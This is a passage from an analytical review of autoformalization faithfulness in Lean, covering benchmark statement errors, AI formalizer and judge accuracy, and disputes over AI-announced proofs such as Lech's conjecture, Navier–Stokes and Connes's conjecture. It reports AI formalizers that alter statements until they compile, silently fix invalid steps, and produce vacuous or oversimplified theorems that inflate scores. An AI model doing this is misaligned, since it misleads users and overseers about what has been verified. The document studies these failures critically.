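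In ProofNet, the benchmark of undergraduate exercises, the number of faults found depended greatly on the search method. The hazard-finding programs certified only 5 faults in its 371 original statements. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, found mistakes in 118 of the 371, or 32%. They read all the statements three times, looked for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and studied an AI prover's proofs in case any relied on a flaw they had missed.

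*Ground False* (An and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher count, classifying 204 of 367 ProofNet statements (56%) as unfaithful after Lean checks, an AI judge and human review. Of these, 104 were false and the other 100 were not false but did not match the exercise. Part of the increase may come from a stricter standard, and the paper describes judgements of faithfulness as subjective. For example, Feng and colleagues note that later annotators rejected the exercise with complex scalars only. Across six other benchmarks, the same method classified between 4.8% and 60.0% of statements as unfaithful, a range that An and colleagues attribute mainly to how carefully the curators had worked.

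MiniF2F contains 488 problems from mathematics competitions and textbooks. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal and informal versions of every problem, found discrepancies in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the original statements were impossible to prove. Another 169 were simpler than the problems they came from, 81 of them excessively so.

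Impossible statements lower a prover's score, while weakened ones raise it. After Ospanov and colleagues repaired the 16 impossible statements, the prover Goedel-V2 could prove 9 of them, but restoring the simplified problems to their original difficulty lowered its score by more. Its overall score on the benchmark's test half fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. The older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 21 of the 45 most simplified test problems but only 10 of the corrected versions.

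Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a smaller test of the first effect. They took 20 problems that had certified faults and that neither of two provers could solve, and corrected the statements by hand. One prover then solved 3 and the other 2. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and if they roughly cancel, its scores look reasonable even though many statements are wrong.

### Statements written by AI systems

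Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested AI formalizers on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their main system was GPT-5.2 run as an agent with access to draft translations, a search tool and Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), and 131 (57.7%) also passed both judges.

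Three human reviewers checked all 67 statements that compiled but that the judges had rejected. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert examined 70 of the statements the judges had accepted and agreed that 67 were faithful. With these corrections, about 138 statements are faithful, which is 61% of the whole set and 70% of those that compiled.

Many of the errors came from attempts to satisfy the compiler. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When Zhang and colleagues let it see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The feedback raised the number of accepted statements from 45 to 127, but an agent that rewrites a statement until it compiles can lose the intended meaning. Across all configurations with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the statements from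 runs of one or two steps and 11.5% of those from runs of 19 to 24 steps. The longer runs probably also involved harder statements.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a group of AI agents to convert 20 research papers on optimization, including their proofs, into Lean. Four experts compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts assigned to each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. Thirteen papers had no errors, and the worst had 6 errors in 24 items. The experts asked whether each item kept its meaning in the context of the whole paper, so they accepted a statement to which the agents had added an assumption that the paper makes elsewhere.

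All 494 items had complete proofs when the experts reviewed them, including the 21 unfaithful ones. One of the 21 comes from a remark that a certain trajectory converges strongly if a space has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean statement assumes this property and concludes the same property, without mentioning the trajectory. Its proof is a single word, and an AI agent had checked the statement's meaning and approved it.

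Both of these tests used published mathematics as input, but a system that checks students' work also has to translate mistakes. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built such a system for a linear algebra course and observed students using it in 23 sessions. Two researchers who knew the course, with the instructor settling disagreements, judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). The overall rate was 3%, because most steps were correct. In 12 cases, the student's mistake, such as a missing transpose, prevented the Lean code from compiling, and the system removed the mistake while repairing the code.

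*FaithformBench* tests this tendency on a larger scale. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it invalid. Eight formalizers translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each result. If the prover proves an altered step, the formalizer has silently corrected it. If it refutes an original step, the formalizer has introduced an error. The method counts only these cases and outputs that aren't valid Lean, so it gives a lower bound on unfaithfulness. A weak prover may miss some cases, which can only lower the bound.

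Three AI judges confirmed that, on average, 97.8% of the altered steps were invalid, as intended, and human annotators agreed with one of the judges on 95.9% of a sample of 219. All four formalizers trained specifically for Lean often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Goedel did so most often on the three harder datasets, though it was also the best of the four at translating valid steps. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. Cornish and colleagues repeated the test on the specialized formalizers, using simple rules to alter the steps, such as changing a number. The share of altered steps that Goedel made provable rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder datasets. The researchers suggest that cruder errors are easier for a formalizer to detect and correct, although the rules also occasionally leave a step true.

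### Why the rates differ

The choice of model makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues also gave their 227 statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rated 83% of each model's translations acceptable, compared with 21% of its own under the same conditions. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

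Library coverage matters because a formalizer that has to write its own definitions has more chances to make mistakes. Bai and colleagues built a supporting library of definitions and results in optimization, partly from a standard textbook, before converting any papers. This may explain some of the difference between their 95.7% and the much lower rates elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect with GPT-5.2. Without Lean's error messages, a tool for looking up Mathlib's definitions and searching the web raised the acceptance rate by about 14 percentage points. With error messages, the tool made no clear difference.

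The effect of difficulty is harder to separate from the other causes. A step in a student's proof usually involves a few objects that the course has already defined, while the main theorem of a research paper may depend on many specialized definitions. But the error rate was lower for the papers in *Paper2Lean* than for the textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation*, so a stronger system with a better library can outweigh the effect of harder mathematics.

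Estimates also depend on who or what judges the translations. Ospanov and colleagues found that an AI judge approved about 97% of the miniF2F translations by the formalizer Herald, which had up to 128 attempts at each problem, while Lean experts approved about 66%. The comparison may not be quite fair, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled. When formalizers had a single attempt, the same kind of AI judge was often too strict. It approved 58.6% of the formalizer Kimina's translations of the original test problems, while the experts approved 88.1%. *ProofGate* reports that a cruder judge, a program that compares texts for similarity, marked 15.2% of the miniF2F test items as misaligned, far fewer than the discrepancies that Ospanov and colleagues found by reading.

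Human reviewers disagree as well. One textbook statement in *Beyond Compilation* says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

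A judge's mistakes matter more as formalizers improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all statements are unfaithful, 79% of the statements the judge rejects are in fact unfaithful. If only 1% of all statements are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%.

Something similar seems to have happened with the two newer models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each case using Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. This second review classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2, defects in the textbook statements, or both. The review isn't fully independent, since Claude reviewed some of its own translations, and it missed about one error in six on earlier cases with human labels. Nobody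 reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' true error rates are unknown.

### Faithfulness among proved statements

Most of these rates are for the statements a formalizer writes. A user who receives an answer with a proof sees only the statements a prover has proved, and the rate among those can be higher or lower.

Suppose a formalizer translates 1,000 true claims. Of its statements, 700 are faithful, 200 are false, and 100 are unfaithful but too easy. The prover proves none of the false ones and 90% of the easy ones, which is 90 statements. The outcome then depends on how often it can prove the faithful ones:

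| Success on faithful statements | Faithful and proved | Too easy and proved | Faithful share of proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 90 | 28% |
| 30% | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 90% | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |

In general, let F be the share of faithful statements and W the share that are too easy, and let p and q be the prover's success rates on each. The faithful share of the proved statements is

> Fp / (Fp + Wq)

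A proof is evidence of faithfulness when this is greater than F, which happens when p/q is greater than W/(1 − F). In the example, that threshold is 0.1/0.3, or one third. If the prover succeeds on faithful statements less than a third as often as on easy ones, a proof makes it less likely that the statement is faithful. When p and q are equal, the user learns from a proof only that the statement isn't one of the false ones. That raises the faithful share from 70% to 700 out of 800, or 87.5%, and even a prover that succeeded on every true statement would not raise it further.

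The same formula applies to the ProofNet figures from *Ground False*. Of the 367 statements, 163 were faithful, 104 were false, and 100 were unfaithful without being false. If a prover proved every statement that isn't false, the faithful share would rise from 44% of all statements to 62% of the proved ones, but more than a third of those would still be unfaithful.

In two studies, a low share of proved statements were faithful to the original problems. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check AI answers to mathematical problems. The system produced 314 proved statements, and an automatic check classified 73.6% of them as correct and nontrivial. A person then compared a sample of 45 with the original problems, and based on that comparison, only about 43% of the proved statements were estimated to be faithful.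 The estimate is imprecise because it depends on one annotator and a small sample. In one unfaithful case, the problem's answer was 129, but the proved statement was merely that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

Ospanov and colleagues gave the miniF2F test problems, in ordinary language, to the formalizer Kimina paired with the prover Goedel-V2. The pair produced proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but the proof matched the original competition problem for only 49.2%, so 63% of the proofs were of the right problem. On the corrected benchmark, with the same prover, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so 94% of the proofs were. Most of the difference came from removing oversimplified versions of the problems.

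This helps to assess Buzzard's remark that, for Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups, the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. Mathematicians already accept the theorem, so a faithful statement of it should be provable, and Axiom's prover has a good chance of proving it. Browning and colleagues report that the company's prover had proved 40 of the 50 AnnalsChallenge statements by October 2026. With p that high, a proof should raise confidence in the statement, by an amount that depends on how many of the likely mistakes would make the theorem false. In ProofNet, false statements were about as common as other unfaithful ones. If the same were true here, the proof would rule out about half of the possible mistakes, and somebody would have to read the definitions to look for the rest.

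For an open problem, p is harder to estimate because nobody knows whether the faithful statement is true or how hard it is to prove. A suspiciously easy proof, as in the Goldbach example, is still a useful warning. Browning and colleagues looked for such proofs in their audit of AnnalsChallenge. They told the AI models not to attempt the full proofs from the papers but to look for a simpler proof or a disproof, either of which would indicate a misformalization.

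## Did the AI proofs announced in 2025 and 2026 answer the right questions?

AI companies announced several hundred new mathematical results in late 2025 and 2026, many of them with Lean code. Critics soon found places where the code and the announcement did not match. Their complaints involve three comparisons:

- The Lean theorem and the paper's theorem. If these differ, the kernel has not checked the result that the paper reports.
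- The Lean proof and the paper's proof. If only these differ, the theorem is still true, but the written argument has no formal check behind it.
- The problem as written and the problem as meant. The paper and the Lean code can agree completely and still answer an easier question than the one mathematicians cared about.

### OpenAI's release of 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by its models. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a critique of the release, counts full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI says the models spent an average of three hours on each result. Many of the papers came with Lean code. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes the implicit justification, which is that readers should regard a result as true as long as the statement in the article matches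 the one in the Lean file.

Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that in about 38 cases the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, so it cannot prove it. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It only presented the code as accompanying the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released the collection before some of the formalizations were complete.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, in which OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how singular a geometric object is at a point. The conjecture predicts that multiplicity cannot decrease along a flat map, a well-behaved kind of map between rings. The paper's theorem has no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers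 an impressive achievement but not the conjecture. The Lean file is in a folder of challenges for comparator, which can confirm that the proof establishes the corollary, but a user who wants to know about Lech's conjecture has to notice that the corollary is a different statement.

Buzzard says that "around 45%" of the 722 papers, or about 325, have Lean code, but also gives a figure of 290 theorems, which would be 40% if each belonged to a different paper. Buzzard doesn't explain the difference. One guess is that the first figure includes every paper with some Lean code, while the second counts only distinct theorems. The 38 cases are 12% of 325 or 13% of 290, so the choice of figure makes little difference. If the remaining statements are all faithful, Lean has checked the main theorem of roughly 250 to 290 papers, well under half of the release. Buzzard has no reason to expect further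 failures but notes that nobody has systematically tested the rest.

A Lean theorem can also cover the main result and leave out one of its consequences. Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture says that if ab = 1 in a certain kind of ring built from a field and a group, then ba = 1. OpenAI's paper 197 constructs a counterexample. Elek and Szabó proved that the group in any such counterexample cannot be sofic, which means roughly that finite permutations cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the methods in the release, points out that the Lean statement does not say the group is non-sofic. This omission matters much less than the one for Lech's conjecture, because the missing consequence follows from the checked statement by Elek and Szabó's published theorem.

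OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated 4 December 2026, has a similar gap. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. A space that violates it is called an exotic sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one exotic sphere exists, while the papers state that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the checked proof answers whether the conjecture is true, but readers who want to know how many exotic spheres there are have to rely on the papers.

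### The Navier–Stokes proof

In early September 2026, judging by the date of a Scientific American (2026) report, OpenAI announced its proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that the written proof could still contain errors.

Their first example is the estimate for which the paper uses m + 4 derivatives and the Lean code m + 5. The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a series. Both have to solve an equation for a periodic function of two variables, by dividing each of its Fourier coefficients by a number that can be very small. Each coefficient has an index k, a pair of whole numbers, and the division can enlarge the coefficient by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Having four extra derivatives makes the coefficients smaller by a factor of (1 + |k|)⁴. What remains is

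> (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ = (1 + |k|)⁻³

The sum of this over all pairs k is finite because the number of pairs at a distance of about r from the origin grows only in proportion to r. The paper therefore needs four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses five, one for the division and four for a general lemma that it then applies. The lemma leads to a series with exponent 4, where exponent 3 would have been enough. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem with this looser estimate, so the theorem does not depend on the sharper one.

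The second example is a bound on an integral that involves pressure. It belongs to an argument that two solutions of the same problem must have equal velocities. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. The argument bounds the integral over a region of size R, using a quantity B that measures the size of w in the region and, in Lean, another quantity A that measures the size of its gradient. With C for a constant, the two bounds are:

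> Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
>
> Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, since dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4), but the others do not. The paper also bounds B in terms of A, but deriving the paper's bound from the Lean one would require an inequality in the other direction.

The methods differ too. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier version of that theorem, which follows directly from Fourier analysis. This version requires an extra derivative, which is why A appears. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time rather than at almost every time, as in the paper.

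Bastounis and colleagues attribute such differences to how AI systems write Lean proofs. The system starts with a formal theorem and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel does not compare the two arguments, so any valid proof ends the search. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Even when the written proof is correct, the Lean proof may take a different route. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes to a basis in which A is diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean version omits this step and uses the fact that the trace is already a sum of squares.

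OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers on fluid equations. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take it to include the intermediate numbered estimates. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare each of the two passages with the code, it took about three minutes per passage to find the differences, but confirming them took careful manual work.

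*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes result among formalized theorems as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", where "forced" means that an external force acts on the fluid. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem allows a proof of breakdown to use a smooth force chosen by the solver, subject to some conditions. A forced breakdown can therefore answer the problem as written without settling whether a fluid with no external force can break down, which is how many people would understand the question. OpenAI's companion result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, has no external force.

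### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal model. One disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s about group von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators that can be built from any countable group. Different groups often give the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that this cannot happen for groups that are ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and that also have property (T), a strong form of rigidity. The model constructed infinitely many different groups that have both properties and all give the same algebra, then formalized the result in Lean.

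In September, Nielsen declared the disproof invalid in a paper on PhilArchive. TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes the abstract. In it, Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, finding two independent ways it fails, and formalizing both obstructions in Lean with no errors and no "sorry". Nielsen concludes that the conjecture "remains open".

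The two sides therefore cite Lean for opposite conclusions. If Lean is consistent and its kernel works correctly, it cannot accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. So either the two formal theorems are about different groups or properties, or at least one of them differs from what its author reports. Both files could compile in either case, so somebody has to compare the definitions to find out which is true.

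Other work shows the conjecture is false regardless of the problems with OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructs a different pair of groups that have both properties and the same algebra. Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol but worked independently of OpenAI, and had assembled a preliminary manuscript by 27 July. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another pair. Nielsen would also have to refute both papers to defend the conjecture.

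Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties, and explains why they share an algebra. For example, the whole numbers modulo 4 form a group with four elements, and so do pairs of whole numbers modulo 2. The groups differ because only the first has an element of order four, meaning that it takes four copies of the element to sum to zero. But the algebra built from either group is four copies of the complex numbers, so it doesn't record how the elements add up. OpenAI's construction combines infinite groups of these two types with a third group that acts on them. Because the third group has no elements of finite order other than the identity, the combined groups still differ, and only one of them has elements of order four. The hard part is making the action match on both sides and proving that the groups have the two properties.

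Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results. Only one covered the Connes result, and it found the main construction sound. They note that Zhou's pair confirms that the conjecture is false but does not reproduce OpenAI's infinite family. According to MathWorld, Sorin Popa asked whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra, and OpenAI's family shows that infinitely many can. Nielsen's objection could still matter for Popa's question, which the two other pairs do not answer.

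Critics can also check the wrong statement. An early audit of another of the ten results, in quantum information, seemed to find that a condition had the wrong sign. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that software had dropped a line above a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

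### Erdős problem 124

Problem 124 in the online catalogue of Erdős's questions is an example of a correct proof of an easier problem. It starts with several different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, such that

> 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the dᵢ, using each power of each dᵢ at most once.

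The answer depends on which powers are available. In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a hard version that allows only powers with an exponent of at least k, for any fixed k ≥ 1, and requires that the numbers dᵢ have no common factor. Erdős later stated the question without these restrictions, which makes the power dᵢ⁰ = 1 available for each dᵢ. The catalogue includes both versions and notes some doubt about what Erdős intended. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which proved the version that allows 1s and formalized the proof in Lean.

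That version has a short proof. List all the available powers in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each dᵢ. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. If every term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. This is a known result called Brown's criterion. To confirm that the list meets it, let N be the next term. For each d, the earlier powers add up to

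> 1 + d + … + d^(m−1) = (d^m − 1)/(d − 1)

where d^m is the first power of d not yet used. Since d^m is at least N, this sum is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding up over all the dᵢ and using the condition at the start gives a total of at least N − 1, as required.

The argument can't start without the 1s. With k = 1, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of its terms equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. A solver has to show that such gaps eventually stop, which Aristotle's proof doesn't do.

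The Lean theorem matches a question that Erdős wrote down, so the formalizers made no mistake, and comparing the code with his text would not reveal a problem. In the terms of *Formal Conjectures*, any error is at the source level. Mathematicians could recognize the easier version because an earlier paper stated the harder one and because the proof was so short.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. The main complaint was that the Lean theorems did not match those in the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote three members of the Lean community who examined the project.

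Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked at it, could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent read the algebraic geometry code, which according to Meta's website covered about 60% of a book. He said the system appeared to have proved exactly the results that were already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Such statements can be faithful, but they are little evidence that the system can formalize a textbook. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in algebraic geometry.

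Authors who are critical of AI translation chose these comments, which cover parts of the project, so they do not give an error rate for all 26 books. But McCarthy's finding is hard to reconcile with Meta's figure for that book. Meta's system did check for faithfulness and cheating, mostly by using other AI models.

### HumanLean and Leonardo de Moura's reply

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) describes an audit of AI-generated mathematics from OpenAI and the company Axiom, along with 29 other AI-assisted proofs. The auditors, a group led by ETH Zurich computer scientist Martin Vechev, found inconsistencies across all of these sources. Some code did not correctly state the paper's main theorem. In other cases, the code used a different method from the one the paper described. The report does not count the two kinds separately, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches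 cast doubt on a theorem.

The group built HumanLean, a system that produces formalizations people can read and compare with the paper. Vechev argues that there are too few experts to check the existing code, which is hard to read because no human wrote it. HumanLean writes out assumptions and cites the external results that an argument uses. This makes a formalization easier to follow, but if a cited result enters the Lean code as an assumption instead of a theorem, the kernel does not check its proof.

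In a test of HumanLean on nine papers from various fields, human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but nine papers are too few to show that HumanLean makes mismatches rare. Buzzard found that the Lean code omits the main theorem for about 13% of OpenAI's results. If HumanLean's formalizations had serious mismatches at that rate, a test of nine papers would still find none about 29% of the time (0.87⁹ ≈ 0.29).

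Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, agrees that "mistakes in stating problems are serious" but is less concerned if a valid Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper, because the kernel checks the proof whether or not a person can read it. De Moura also questions whether another AI tool is the right solution.

Most formalizations would fail a test that required them to match their source text exactly. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) describes 4,076 differences between Lean code and the mathematical texts behind it. These differences come from the 171 projects left after the researchers discarded 661 others for reasons such as incomplete code and misformalization. The paper also reports that AI models often waste millions of tokens, the small units of text they process, trying to translate a source word for word before it becomes clear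 that Lean does not allow it.

De Moura's distinction works well for a user who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. The missing statement leaves that user without a checked answer on Lech's conjecture, while the different pressure bound in the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't affect the answer. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives in new work needs that estimate itself to be checked, and Lean has checked only a weaker one.

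## Can the match between question and formal statement be proved?

No proof assistant can certify that a formal statement matches the intended question, because a formal proof connects one formal expression to another, and an intention is not a formal expression. Some researchers have tried to show that the problem is more fundamental than this, and others have tried to work around it.

### The regress

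Suppose a user doubts whether a formal statement S expresses the intended question. The user could write the question more carefully in Lean, as a second statement T, and ask for a proof that S and T are equivalent. Lean can check that proof, but T is also a formal statement, so the same doubt applies to it and to any further statement. Eventually someone has to read one of the statements and judge whether it means what they had in mind.

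In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) objected to early attempts to prove programs correct. They argued that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so at some stage someone has to move from one to the other, and that step must be informal. They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial.

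Translating the Lean code back into English does not avoid the problem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the user can then compare two English texts, but somebody still has to establish that the translation describes the code accurately.

Deriving an already reviewed formal statement from a new one can still be useful. When Anthropic's team derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from their own, they did not prove that either one expresses Fermat's claim, but they connected a new line of code to one that experts had already reviewed. Pollack imagines a distant future in which mathematicians state new conjectures in accepted formal definitions from the start, so nobody needs to ask whether a string of symbols is really the theorem. Until then, Pollack considers this check no harder than the one journal readers already make when they decide whether the theorem on the page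 is the one its author claims to have proved.

### A number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is beyond any computer program, not only beyond a proof checker. In their example, a textbook author chooses a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines a number m:

> m is the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k.

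The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark holds for every number, but r exists only if m does. If p is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so m = 1 and r = 1/2. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no m and no r. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator has to translate the remark in the first case and refuse in the second. To do so, it must find out whether this is true:

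> ∃n ∀x₁ … ∀x_k p(n, x₁, …, x_k) ≠ 0

They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial when k is at least 9. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it in every case.

1. Number all computer programs. A theorem from the work on Hilbert's tenth problem provides a single polynomial q(e, n, x₁, …, x₉) with the following property: the equation q = 0 has a solution in x₁, …, x₉ exactly when program e stops on input n.
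2. Choose a program and replace e by its number. What remains is a polynomial in n and nine unknowns, which the textbook author could have chosen as p.
3. For this p, the number m is the smallest input on which the program runs forever. It exists exactly when there is such an input.
4. A method that could always tell whether m exists could therefore tell whether any given program stops on every input.

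The last task is harder than the halting problem. Even a device that could answer every question about a single input could not solve it, roughly because there are infinitely many inputs to check.

Bastounis and colleagues then add more alternations of "there is" and "for all" to the definition of m. Each alternation makes the existence of m harder to decide, and there is no limit to how many they can add. This is why they claim that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem", where "any computational problem" means any problem that a program could solve by taking a fixed, finite number of limits, one inside another.

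### How sInf hides the missing number

A translator might try to avoid the problem by trial and error, revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. One might expect Lean to reject every attempt when r does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues give a counterexample with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. A simplified version of their code is:

```lean
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, x₁ + x₂ ≠ n

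noncomputable def m : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

- The first definition gives n the property NoSolution if no two natural numbers add up to n. No n has this property.
- The second defines m with `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. The word "noncomputable" means that Lean has no procedure for calculating the value.
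- The third defines r as a fraction.
- The last line is the remark from the textbook. The command `ring` proves algebraic identities, whatever number r may be.

The set in the second definition is empty and has no smallest element, so `sInf` returns 0 by default, as Lean does for 1/0. This makes m equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the theorem is the correct but irrelevant fact that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. A reader can't detect the problem from the value of m alone because, according to Mathlib's documentation, `sInf` returns 0 both when the set is empty and when 0 belongs to it.

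Mathlib also has a function, `Nat.find`, that would have exposed the gap. It returns the smallest number with a given property but, according to Mathlib's documentation, requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that used `Nat.find` here would get stuck, because there is no such proof.

### What the undecidability result leaves open

The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to do so. Because the theorem is about all polynomials at once, it also doesn't show that any particular sentence is hard to translate. The halting problem is undecidable too, yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop. When a textbook defines something as "the least n such that", its author usually has a reason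 to believe that such an n exists, and the translator can use that reason.

A more basic objection is that a translator may not need to know whether m exists. Somebody can translate "the largest prime number is odd" into French without knowing whether there is a largest prime, and the French sentence will have the same fault as the English one. Lean does not allow a definition without a value, but a translator can write the question of existence into the statement. There are at least three ways to treat it:

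| Treatment of m | If m exists | If m does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Default value from `sInf` | Provable | Provable, but about r = 1 |
| Existence as an assumption | Provable | Provable, but vacuous |
| Existence as part of the claim | True, but perhaps impossible to prove | False |

The translator can write any of these without deciding whether m exists. The second version is weaker than the textbook's remark if the author also meant to assert that m exists, and the third includes that assertion. A reader can see from either of these two versions that the existence of m is at issue, but can't see this from `sInf`.

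Bastounis and colleagues do not discuss stating existence as an explicit assumption. They hold that if r does not exist and Lean accepts a translation, the translation must be wrong. By that rule, the second version would also be a mistranslation whenever m does not exist, even though it asserts only what would follow if m existed. The undecidability result depends on this strict requirement. The result shows that no program can always tell whether a mathematical description refers to anything, which is a different task from translating the description into Lean.

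The result also explains few of the errors that people find. A translator that swaps two quantifiers or forgets that 0 is a natural number has made an ordinary mistake, which no theorem about computation makes unavoidable. In Bastounis and colleagues' own example, a translator asked to formalize "there are infinitely many odd numbers" misreads "odd" as "prime". The formal statement is true and has a well-known proof, which Lean accepts.

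### The certificate in *The Faithfulness Gap*

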